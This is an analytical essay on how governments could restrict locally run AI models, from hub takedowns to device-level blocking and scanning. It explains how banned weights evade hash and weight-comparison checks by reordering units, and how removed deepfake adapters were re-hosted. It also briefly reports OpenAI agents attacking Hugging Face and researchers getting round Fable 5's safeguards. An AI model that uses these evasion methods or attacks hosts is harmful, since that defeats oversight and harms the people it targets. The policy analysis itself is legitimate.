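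**In China**, the rules don't apply to someone who uses a model alone. Publishing a model's weights probably doesn't count as providing a service to the public, although the rules don't say so directly. Anyone who puts a model behind a public chat page becomes a provider, however small their computer is. Providers must control the content, have an agreement with registered users and report illegal use, and they might also need a security assessment.

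She therefore has no duties at home under any of the five laws, and publishing the weights probably doesn't change that. Offering a public chat page in China would give her duties, because the law there depends on what she offers to others rather than how much computing power she used.

### The EU bans that mention use

In July 2026, the EU added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, one on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps that undress people in photographs, and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* reports that the bans cover placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. They therefore apply to makers, sellers and at least some users.

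These bans have no compute threshold. They would apply if the hobbyist had instead fine-tuned an image model to undress people and offered it as an app, even if the fine-tuning took only a few hours. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the bans also cover some systems that aren't designed to make such images but could produce them, which could affect developers of general image models. Regulators will have to decide whether a developer who released an open model with good safeguards is responsible for what happens after someone removes them.

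It is less clear whether the bans cover a person who makes such images at home and never shares them. The word "use" suggests that they do. But Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the Act's obligations, and the Act's definition of a deployer also excludes them. The exclusion probably covers someone who keeps the images private, unless a court or the Commission decides otherwise. Someone who posts the images or uses them to threaten the victim can hardly claim it. National criminal law may apply in either case, and the ban on child abuse material includes a "without right" defence that depends on national law.

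Violations fall into the Act's highest penalty tier, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). In the 2024 text, that tier carries fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Authorities can look for violations in app stores, advertisements and public websites, and victims can report images they come across, but these methods would not reveal purely private use.

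### Two ways to read these laws

The enacted laws suggest that governments can regulate AI without regulating the people who use it, at least for the aims of those laws. California can find out how a company assesses catastrophic risk, and the EU can obtain documentation for a model that runs on a laptop without knowing who owns the laptop. The EU's exclusion of personal use is especially good evidence because its lawmakers considered private users and deliberately left them out.

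But these laws mostly don't try to limit local use. SB 53 lets a developer publish the weights of a very powerful model as long as it files its reports and follows its own safety framework. If the law allows people to run the model at home, the state has no reason to check whether they do. The lack of surveillance under such a law is therefore weak evidence of how a government would enforce a ban on running the model.

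It is therefore closer to the truth to say that no law has yet tried to limit local use, though the EU bans are a partial exception. Those bans show why compute thresholds offer users only limited protection. To stop a particular harm that small models can cause, lawmakers regulated what the software does, and the rule reached hobbyists as well as companies. They may do the same if a small model becomes useful for making weapons. California's legislature recognised in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

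A ban on a harmful use still doesn't have to lead to surveillance of home computers. If European authorities act only against apps, websites and people whose victims come forward, the bans will miss some private use but may prevent much of the harm. That would be better evidence than any of the transparency laws provide that a government can limit local AI without watching private computers. If the authorities find this inadequate and demand controls on devices, the critics' prediction will look much stronger.

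## Removing models from download sites and hosting services

None of the laws in force stops people from downloading an ordinary open model. A government that wanted to stop them could order websites and cloud companies to remove the model, and there are far fewer of these than users. Unlike a rule on training or release, such an order also works on models that are already public.

Most downloads start at a model hub, a website where developers post weights for others to use. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics. Copies then spread to mirrors, which are other sites offering the same file, and to peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, where downloaders also send pieces of the file to each other. Many people never download the weights and instead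 pay a cloud company to run the model.

| Step | Who can receive an order | What the order misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | The company that runs the site | Copies on other sites and private disks |
| Mirror | Its operator, or the company that rents it a server | Mirrors in countries that ignore the order |
| Peer-to-peer network | Sites that list the files; internet providers | The exchange between users, which has no central operator |
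| Model service in the cloud | The company that offers the model | Customers who rent an empty server and load the weights themselves |
| Rented server | The company that owns the machine | Machines abroad and at home |

A cloud company that sells access to a list of models can remove one in minutes. But when a customer rents an empty server, the company doesn't normally know which model is running on it and would have to look at the customer's files to find out.

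### Recognising a banned file

A download site can search for a banned model by name, but anyone can rename a file. It can also use a hash, a short number that a program calculates from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. Checking uploads against a list of banned hashes takes little computing power and almost never removes the wrong file.

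Hash matching is easy to defeat because changing one weight in a 27-billion-weight model gives a completely different hash. Users often change files for innocent reasons, such as rounding the weights to 4 bits, converting them to another format or fine-tuning them. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family is the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. After banning one popular model, a hub might have to look for thousands of variants whose hashes aren't on any list.

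Comparing weights catches many of these variants. Goniomma's *Washington pulls Claude's foreign plug* (2026), an anonymous news digest, describes a model called Rio that turned out to be a blend of about 60% Nex-N2 and 40% a Qwen model. Every block of weights in Rio's 60 layers matched that blend, and without its built-in instructions, Rio gave its name as Nex 79% of the time.

Coincidence can't explain such a match. The weights of two independently trained models are nearly unrelated, and the chance correlation between two blocks of n weights is about 1 ÷ √n. For ten million weights that is about 0.0003, so a correlation of 0.9 would be nearly 3,000 times larger.

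Someone who expects this test can get around it by reordering the internal units of each layer and making matching changes in the next, which moves the weights to different positions without changing the model's answers. A more careful comparison can undo the reordering, but it can't identify a new model trained on the banned one's answers, because that model's weights are new, and it can't inspect an encrypted archive. A hub could refuse encrypted files, but a general file-storage company could hardly do so without turning away customers who have good reasons to encrypt.

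### How a letter took Claude Fable 5 offline

Enforcement is much easier when the developer has the only copy, as Anthropic did of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two closed models it switched off in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order to exclude foreigners also covered Anthropic's own employees, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

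The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and Fable became available to the public again on 1 July. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The government never published either letter in the Federal Register, its official journal, so other companies can't tell what would lead to a similar order against them.

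The letter worked because Fable's weights were on servers Anthropic controlled, and everyone who used the model had to go through those servers. If the Commerce Department sent the same letter to a company hosting GLM-5.2, that company's customers could switch to another host of the same model or run it on their own machines. The department would need to reach every host that American customers can use. Doing so might stop most American use of a model like Kimi K3, which is too large for home computers. But it would stop only hosted use of a model small enough to fit on a gaming card.

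### The case that removal is enough

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI in business at the Wharton School, argued in June 2026 that a US ban would stop companies from using and hosting open models, even though private downloads would continue. This is plausible because companies have auditors, insurers and staff who might report them, and few would risk prosecution to save money on AI.

Many companies might give up the models without a ban. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, the White House and other agencies had considered making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. The OpenAI strategist Dean Ball predicted that legal uncertainty alone would make regulated companies avoid the models. He also warned against frightening the largest cloud companies, because startups would then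 move to "sketchier providers". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no blanket ban had followed by mid-October.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy 2026, Tech Policy Press) makes the fullest argument for removal. MacCarthy wants to outlaw only the open models that fail a safety assessment, and calls a ban on all of them a terrible idea. He argues that outlawing the failing models would drive them underground, where they would be as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as stolen credit cards. He points out that governments also ban guns, child abuse images and copyright infringement, although some people break those laws too.

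He is right that a law can do good without stopping everyone. He also claims that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. That is roughly true of Kimi K3, but a person can get a 13.5 GB model from a stranger and run it at home.

MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication. How fast they spread depends on the size of the file. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 13.5 GB file takes 18 minutes to download. If everyone who has a copy passes one on at that speed, the number of copies doubles every 18 minutes and reaches about a thousand in three hours. Kimi K3 at 4 bits takes 31 hours per copy on the same connection, so reaching a thousand copies would take nearly two weeks. Servers with faster connections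 would shorten both times. A removal order issued the next morning could still slow the spread of the largest models but would come too late for the small ones.

Removal, like a release ban, would hurt defenders. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model on its own systems to analyse the attack, because hosted models had blocked the work. A ban on company use would have prevented this.

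### What happened to the deepfake models

The closest evidence on removal comes from image models. Civitai, a site for sharing them, used to offer small add-on files, known as adapters or LoRAs, that make a general image model produce pictures of a particular person. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 33,804 were flagged for the likeness of a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 such files across Civitai and Hugging Face, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai. A decision by Civitai alone could therefore affect most of the supply.

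In May 2025 Civitai banned these files, citing new laws and pressure from the companies that process its card payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 files, but it had given uploaders short notice before the removal, and users organised on Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later reported that more than 5,000 of the files were on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted.

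The uploaders had given the files names like "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name found nothing. People who knew about a separate archive site could enter a banned file's old name, link or SHA-256 hash there to find the new copy. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to delete every exact copy, since researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of them.

Hugging Face waited for people to report tools for making deepfake porn. Transformer sent the company a list of links in July 2025 for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and the company removed some of the files but not others. It also left the main uploaders' accounts open, although just a few people seemed to have posted much of the collection. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many such tools and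 most of those accounts still on the site.

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that run on its machines and that people can use in a browser without downloading anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin had a language model review the code of the most popular ones. Only 3% of those producing images or video checked their output, and none checked the requests or pictures that users submitted. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models they tried would undress a person in a photograph. They note that most people who make such images use cloud services rather than local software, so a rule on hosts could prevent a lot of this abuse without affecting anyone's own computer.

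Hugging Face's inaction doesn't prove that removal fails. Its content policy forbade sexual content made without consent, but it risked little by leaving the tools up because neither American nor British law explicitly forbade distributing them. The EU's ban on such systems, which applies from December 2026, will be a better test if regulators enforce it against hubs. The files were also easier to re-upload than most language models because they were adapters, which are far smaller than the models they modify.

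The Civitai ban made the files harder to find for anyone who hadn't heard of the archive. None of these investigations measured whether people made fewer fake images as a result.

Leaving removal to a company's judgment can also lead to inconsistent decisions. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that one of the company's founders took down a voice model of the Chinese president, citing "political purposes" as one reason, while nearly identical models of President Biden stayed up. A legal duty with published criteria would make such decisions easier to challenge.

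### TikTok and the Pirate Bay

The United States has tried to remove popular software by regulating the companies that distribute and host it. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. Stores and hosting companies that violated the law risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, but users faced no penalty. On 18 January 2025, TikTok stopped working in the United States and disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores.

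The service returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised not to enforce the law immediately, but the app stayed out of both stores until 13 February. During those weeks, people who already had the app could use it, but new users couldn't install it from the stores. Only the server shutdown had affected everyone. Local models don't depend on a server, so a government can't cut off existing users by having one shut down.

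Research on film piracy gives a better idea of how people respond when a government blocks a website. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Brett Danaher and colleagues studied what British internet users did after courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. When providers blocked only the Pirate Bay in 2012, users moved to other pirate sites and to virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country, and their use of legal services didn't rise. After providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription sites 7–12% more.

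For AI, this suggests that blocking one hub would achieve little and that blocking most of them at once might deter casual users. But a block gets another chance to work each time someone looks for a new film to pirate, whereas a person who wants a model only has to succeed once. Many people who lose access to an open model would be content with a legal, closed service, but those who want help with a crime have a reason to keep looking because the closed service may refuse them.

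### Hosts abroad

MacCarthy thinks the real gap is offshore hosts beyond the reach of American law. After the Fable order, a user on an Nvidia developer forum suggested replacing Hugging Face with the Chinese hub ModelScope, in the thread *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*. An American order can't make ModelScope delete a Chinese developer's model. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, and notes that the two governments already work together against child abuse networks.

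China has also started to restrict exports of AI models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its export-control list. Until the list is final, exporters have to register. Licensing Chinese technology to foreigners is one of the activities that require registration, and it could arguably include a licence that lets anyone in the world use a model. But it isn't yet clear what counts as exporting a model. If China applied the rule to downloads, ModelScope could no longer offer new models freely to foreigners, but mirrors elsewhere would still have the old ones.

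A government that can reach the host still has to decide what the ban covers. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council raises some awkward cases: an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, and a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban based on who made the original model would cover the startup's version even if the startup had made it much safer. A ban based on tested abilities would avoid that problem but require someone to test the variants.

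### What hosts and networks would learn about their users

A hosting site doesn't need to know anything about its users to delete a file. This makes removal much less intrusive than most other kinds of enforcement, which is a good reason to try it first. Users lose privacy when a removal order covers only some of them, or when the authorities want to know who already has a copy.

To obey an order that excludes foreigners, a host has to check every user's nationality, including citizens'. Anthropic avoided this by suspending access for everyone, which no company could do for long. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI developers and their customers now have to consider internal controls that account for users' nationality. Cloud companies face similar demands about business customers. In November 2026 Nvidia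 told data-centre operators to limit remote access so that 51% of their business comes from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Checking where a company has its headquarters reveals little about individuals, but checking passports would link a named person to everything they ask a model.

The host can already read those requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, programmed them to return an error message instead of a picture, and collected 1,081 different requests within a week. They deliberately kept no account names or network addresses. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity. A hosting ban that pushes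 people from open models to services like Anthropic's would add to such records.

Download logs create a different risk. A website's server receives the network address of everyone who downloads a file, and the visitor's internet provider can often match the address to a subscriber. If a legislature banned a popular model after its release, the police could use old logs to list people who might still have it. Most of them would have downloaded it legally, and many would have deleted it. The authorities could use the list for prosecutions or searches, so a legislature that wanted only to stop distribution could require hubs to delete their logs after a short time. Investigators don't need these logs on a peer-to-peer network, because anyone who joins a file exchange can see the other participants' addresses.

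Blocking a foreign hub requires less information about individuals. An internet provider can refuse to connect customers to a listed site without recording who tried. But encryption normally hides which file a customer is fetching, so the provider has to either block the whole site, including thousands of harmless models, or leave all of it open. The provider could look for very large downloads, but size alone doesn't distinguish a 13.5 GB model from a video game.

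People can get around the block with a VPN, so the authorities would have to decide whether to restrict VPNs too. Many companies and individuals use VPNs for ordinary security, so providers would have to distinguish permitted VPN traffic from forbidden traffic. To do that, they would have to monitor the connections of people who have never downloaded a model. This monitoring still wouldn't catch someone who carries the weights across a border on a memory stick.

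## Blocking, monitoring and reporting on the device

To stop people from running a model they have already copied to their own disks, a government would have to act on their computers. It could have those computers block the model, record its use or report their owners.

The government could block a model by requiring graphics card manufacturers to change their drivers. A driver is the software that passes work from other programs to the card, so it could compare a model's weights with a list of banned models before loading them. A monitoring system might log which models the computer ran and when, perhaps with the prompts, for an inspector or police officer to read later. A reporting system would send an alert when it found a banned model or a suspicious prompt.

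| | Restriction: a driver blocks listed weights | Monitoring: a log of model runs | Reporting: an automatic alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the software inspect? | Weights on their way to the graphics card | The model, the time and possibly the prompts | Weights, prompts or both |
| Where does the decision take place? | On the device | Wherever somebody reads the log | On the device, perhaps with a review elsewhere |
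| What leaves the device? | Nothing | Nothing until somebody copies or seizes the log | The finding and the owner's identity |
| Who can change the rules? | Whoever writes the list and issues driver updates | Whoever decides what the log records and who may read it | Whoever controls the list, the alert threshold and the updates |
| Can the owner switch it off? | Yes, unless the device accepts only approved drivers | Same, and the owner may be able to delete the log | Same, and staying offline delays the alert |

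A log would take up little space. At about four characters per token, someone who read and wrote 100,000 tokens a day would fill less than 150 MB a year. But a log that included prompts could reveal more than an alert, because it would also contain harmless conversations about an illness or a divorce. People other than the police might also read it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by 14 security researchers of scanning on personal devices, warns that criminals, hostile states and controlling partners could all exploit such software.

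### How Apple planned to find abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced a reporting system that would look for known images of child sexual abuse. It could eventually have run on more than a billion devices. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes how the phone and Apple's servers would share the work:

1. Child-safety organisations give Apple hashes of known abuse images. Apple puts an encrypted list of them into the phone's operating system.
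2. Before a photo goes to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo store, the phone calculates its NeuralHash. This is a perceptual hash, which stays the same when someone resizes a picture, crops it slightly or turns it black and white.
3. The phone compares this hash with the list by a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which hides the result from the phone and its owner. It then uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a reduced copy of the picture.
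4. Apple's servers can't read any voucher until the account reaches a threshold number of matches. The method splits a key into shares. If the threshold is ten, for example, any ten shares open the vouchers, while nine reveal nothing.
5. An Apple employee then looks at the reduced copies of the matching photos. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police. The user can appeal.

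Apple would have checked only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so an owner could avoid the checks by not using that service. Apple (2021) wrote in its security review that the system would use only hashes that organisations under at least two different governments had supplied. The phone would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't tell how many matches an account had until it reached the threshold. A second hash on the server would recheck the reduced copies before an employee saw anything.

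Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that weren't abuse images and got three false matches. It got none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be cautious, Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and required 30 matches before flagging an account. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion.

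That claim is plausible if the errors are independent. With an error rate of one in a million, a library of n photos has on average λ = n ÷ 1,000,000 false matches, and the chance of at least 30 is:

P(30 or more) = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ ÷ k!, for k = 30, 31, 32 and so on

For a library of a million photos, this chance is about 1.4 × 10⁻³³, and it would reach one in a trillion only at nearly six million photos. But errors may not be independent. Someone might keep many near-identical shots of the same scene, or an enemy might send them dozens of pictures designed to match.

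### The objections, and Apple's withdrawal

Abelson and colleagues credit Apple with a major engineering effort but conclude that the design wasn't secure or trustworthy. They worry mainly that governments would order Apple to look for other things. The rule about two governments doesn't help if the two cooperate, as Russia and Belarus might. Apple had given way to governments before, for instance by removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

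Apple's security review covers some of this. If a government secretly added a picture of a protest to the list, Apple's reviewers would see that the matching photos weren't abuse images and wouldn't report anyone. The government would have to coerce the reviewers as well, and Apple promised to refuse any such request. This is a good defence against secret additions, but a much weaker one against a law that openly orders Apple to report something else or to lower the threshold from 30 matches to one.

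The matching itself was also open to attack. A version of NeuralHash was already on people's phones, and outsiders worked out how it functioned in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made harmless images with the same hash as a chosen picture. Apple's second hash and its reviewers might have caught such forgeries, but couldn't have caught abuse images the phone had missed. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment on several perceptual hashes in which almost invisible changes let 99.9% of images escape detection.

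Apple delayed its plan to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on iPhones, then dropped it in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). When the child-safety group Heat Initiative later asked why, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that the plan was "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' security and privacy, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) reports. He also warned that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", according to AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection*.

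Apple had commercial reasons to avoid a long public fight, so its withdrawal doesn't prove that safe scanning is impossible. But Apple controls the phone, its operating system and the servers, and it had argued in detail that it could contain these risks. After consulting widely, it decided that it couldn't. A government that wanted similar software on home computers would have to get it working on machines from many manufacturers.

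### Scanning private messages in the EU

The European Commission proposed compulsory scanning in May 2022, in a regulation that critics call "Chat Control". Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the authorities could have ordered messaging services to look for abuse images and grooming, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read such messages, so the scan would have to run on one of those devices. Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in November 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning altogether.

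Since 2021 a temporary exemption from EU privacy law has also let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. In March 2026 Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306, and the exemption lapsed in April. The EU revived it in July through what netzpolitik.org's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* calls a procedural trick. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the new version runs until April 2028 and doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages.

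As of 2 December 2026, the negotiators had not agreed on permanent rules, and a final round of talks was due on 8 December. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament insists that companies search only the messages of particular users, and only with a judge's permission, as *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports.

The two sides had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, wanted to delete the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could allow scanning on users' devices, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

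After more than four years, the EU hasn't required anyone to scan phones, even to fight a crime that almost everyone considers appalling. That counts against the idea that such surveillance is inevitable. But an exemption introduced in 2021 as a temporary measure may soon become permanent, and a late draft put the protection of encryption back in doubt. A law that only blocked AI models could come under the same repeated pressure.

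### Why models and prompts are harder to recognise

Perceptual hashing is possible because people who collect pictures want them to keep looking roughly the same. A model's user only needs it to keep giving the same answers, so the reordering that can hide a model from a hub would also work on the device. A layer with 10,000 internal units has 10,000! possible orders, a number with more than 35,000 digits.

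A model hub can take time to undo such tricks, but a driver has to check a model each time somebody starts it. Even an exact hash of a 13.5 GB file would take about 14 seconds to calculate at one gigabyte a second.

The driver would have one advantage over a hub, because it would receive an encrypted model only after the owner had decrypted it. But the driver receives only blocks of numbers, much like those from a game or a weather simulation. The owner could also avoid the graphics card by running a small model on the computer's main processor, although more slowly.

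If the check were in the programs that run models, people could switch to a program without it. A check in the operating system could cover the main processor too, but Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner at that level could read all the owner's data, record passwords and turn on the microphone.

A government could instead allow only approved models. Abelson and colleagues cite an old computer security principle that access should depend on permission rather than exclusion. Exact hashes would then work well, because any altered file would fail the check. But a hobbyist who fine-tuned a model on old letters couldn't run it until somebody approved it. The driver also can't easily tell weights from other numbers, so scientific software and games might need approval too. Such a rule would give the authorities control over most serious computing, even if no data left the device.

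Evasion is the main difficulty in detecting weights. Monitoring prompts also produces many false alarms, because the software has to judge what a person means. Abelson and colleagues describe a Europol list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns, in several languages. If used on everyone's devices, such a list would presumably flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. A language model could judge context far better than a word list, but it wouldn't know who was asking, and a user could split a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions.

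Human review of prompts would help less than the review of images in Apple's plan, because an employee can usually confirm that an image shows abuse but often can't tell from a prompt what the user intends.

More than 600 scientists argued in a letter to the EU's negotiators that nobody can currently detect grooming or previously unknown abuse images with error rates below a few percent, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The technology chief of the Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles lists of known abuse images, has called such critics' objections misconceptions. Detecting dangerous prompts is probably closer to detecting grooming than to matching known images, because both depend on a person's intentions.

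### One false alarm in a million

A small error rate can still affect many people when software checks everyone. Suppose that it makes a billion checks a day and wrongly raises the alarm once in a million:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 false alarms a day

If each false flag concerns a different person, the system flags 1,000 innocent people every day. Suppose 100 of the billion checks involve a real offender and the software catches them all. Then only 100 of the 1,100 flags, or 9%, are correct. The table shows the results at higher error rates, and how many reviewers would be needed if each spent five minutes on a case and worked eight hours a day.

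| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Correct flags | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.01% | About 10,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.001% | About 104,000 |

Abelson and colleagues put the number of Facebook's human moderators at 15,000. A system that checks prompts with a 1% error rate, which is lower than the scientists think possible for detecting grooming, would need about seven times as many people.

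Apple's design required 30 matches to limit false alarms. That works for photos because false matches are rare and mostly random. With prompts, a 1% error rate would give someone who wrote ten a day 30 false alarms in about ten months. The errors would also fall repeatedly on the same people, so a toxicologist or a crime writer might pass the threshold within weeks. A careful attacker who needed only a few answers might never reach it.

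The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If a driver wrongly blocks a model, the owner notices at once and can complain to the manufacturer. A false log entry may not matter unless somebody reads it. A false report could lead to a closed account, a police file or a search of the owner's home, perhaps before they know the software flagged them. An error rate tolerable for blocking could therefore be unacceptable for reporting.

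### Whether a block stays a block

Critics fear that a government would start by blocking models and later use the same software for surveillance. A block that covers more than a few fixed files needs a list of banned models, regular updates to cover new variants, and a device that prevents the owner from removing the block. A reporting system needs the same things, plus a message to somebody else. That message could contain just a hash and a serial number, which fit into less than 100 bytes, and a computer that downloads updates already has a connection.

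Abelson and colleagues say their analysis also applies to a variant in which the software only warns the user or blocks an action. The security risks do remain, because hackers or a government could still misuse the update system. But users keep their privacy as long as the software sends nothing from the device.

The same software can warn a user privately or inform another person, depending on a setting. When Apple announced its photo scanner, it also described a feature for children's accounts that would blur nude pictures in its Messages app and ask whether the child wanted to continue. The feature would never report anything to Apple or the police, but the parents of a child under 13 could choose to be notified if the child looked at the picture anyway. The child would see two warnings first, so they would know about the notification.

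Updates could also reveal information without any deliberate reporting. A computer that stays offline keeps its old list, so it can run a model banned since its last update. To prevent this, the driver could stop working until it fetches a new list, but then the computer has to contact a server regularly, and the server records each connection. To check that the owner hasn't removed the driver, the server could also require remote attestation, a signed proof of which software the device is running. The block would then produce information about every owner, including those who had never downloaded a model.

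Once software with a reporting function was on every machine, turning that function on would cost almost nothing for each additional person. By contrast, the average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which gives the police a reason to use wiretaps sparingly.

### Whether law and open design can prevent this

Apple's plan suggests some ways to keep a block limited. Everyone would get the same software, so Apple couldn't secretly give one person a different list. Users could compare a fingerprint of the list on their phone with a published one, and outside auditors could check how Apple had compiled it. *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, written by the cryptographer Mihir Bellare and published by Apple, concludes that photos outside the database stay invisible to the system. Cryptography can therefore limit what a scanner reveals, but not what is put on the list.

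A blocklist of model weights would be easier to publish than one of abuse images. Apple had to keep its list secret, partly because some image hashes can reveal what the image shows. Abelson and colleagues cite research that turned hashes from PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system, back into tiny pictures in which people were sometimes recognisable. Nobody can rebuild a model from a short hash, so a government could publish the name and hash of each banned model. Users would then see if it added one for political reasons. A public list would help people test altered copies of a model until one got past the block, but they could do that anyway with the driver on their own computer.

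A legislature could also forbid the driver to send its findings to anyone, require a court to approve each new entry and make the system expire after a few years. Abelson and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. If scanning became widespread, they write, the law would be the only protection, and they call that "a very dangerous place to be". They point to the EU's 2006 directive on storing communications data and to the bulk collection of American phone records under the Patriot Act. The directive also supports the case for legal limits, since the European Court of Justice eventually struck it down.

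Some restrictions on devices have stayed narrow. Abelson and colleagues themselves mention that the software in scanners and copiers that prevents people from copying banknotes is limited to that one purpose. A block on a few named models could be similarly limited if the government accepted that skilled users would get around it. The driver could then carry a short public list and run on computers that their owners could still modify. To stop skilled users too, the government would need locked devices, frequent updates and a way to find machines that no longer had the driver. It would then have most of what it needed to monitor the devices' owners.

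## How scanners and image software refuse to copy banknotes

For more than twenty years, ordinary copiers, scanners and image programs have blocked the copying of banknotes, apparently without reporting the people who try. Colour photocopiers detect a pattern of small circles called the EURion constellation. Many home scanners, printers and image programs contain a separate system, the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which a group of central banks gives to manufacturers.

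### The circles that stop a photocopier

Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, discovered the pattern in early 2002 while experimenting with a colour copier that wouldn't copy banknotes. He named it after the euro and the constellation Orion. Banknotes had carried it since about 1996, but central banks have never officially explained it. Kuhn (2002), in *The EURion Constellation*, describes how a copier can find it:

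1. The copier scans the page and looks at the blue part of the image. The circles are usually yellow, and yellow ink absorbs blue light, so they stand out there.
2. A matched filter looks for circles 1 mm across. It slides a template over the image and scores how well the two agree at each position.
3. The copier checks whether five of the circles form the right arrangement. It could do this by comparing the distances between them, which don't change when someone turns the note on the glass.
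4. If the arrangement matches, the copier refuses the page.

A copier can refuse to copy a banknote by detecting the circles alone. In a test on one machine, *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) found that the circles were both necessary and sufficient to prevent copying. Some cheques and ownership certificates now carry the pattern too. The blog post *You can't photocopy this blogpost (abusing EURion in CSS)* (2024) added it to an ordinary web page and warns that some printers will refuse to print anything that contains it. Other people can therefore extend the restriction to their own documents without changing the copier.

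### From image to refusal in Photoshop

Central bankers wanted something similar for home computers. According to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), the governors of the G10 central banks authorised the work in May 2000. Digimarc, an American company that specialises in hidden watermarks, developed the software.

Murdoch's experiments show that this software doesn't look for the five circles, although EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* reported in 2004 that it also did so. He gave Photoshop CS and Paint Shop Pro many altered pictures of banknotes and recorded which ones they refused. A picture of part of a £10 note opened normally although it contained every known set of circles. When he included one more column of pixels, the software recognised it as money, even after he had blanked out the circles. The smallest piece of a £20 note that it recognised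 was a square of 319 by 319 pixels, about 1.5% of his scan.

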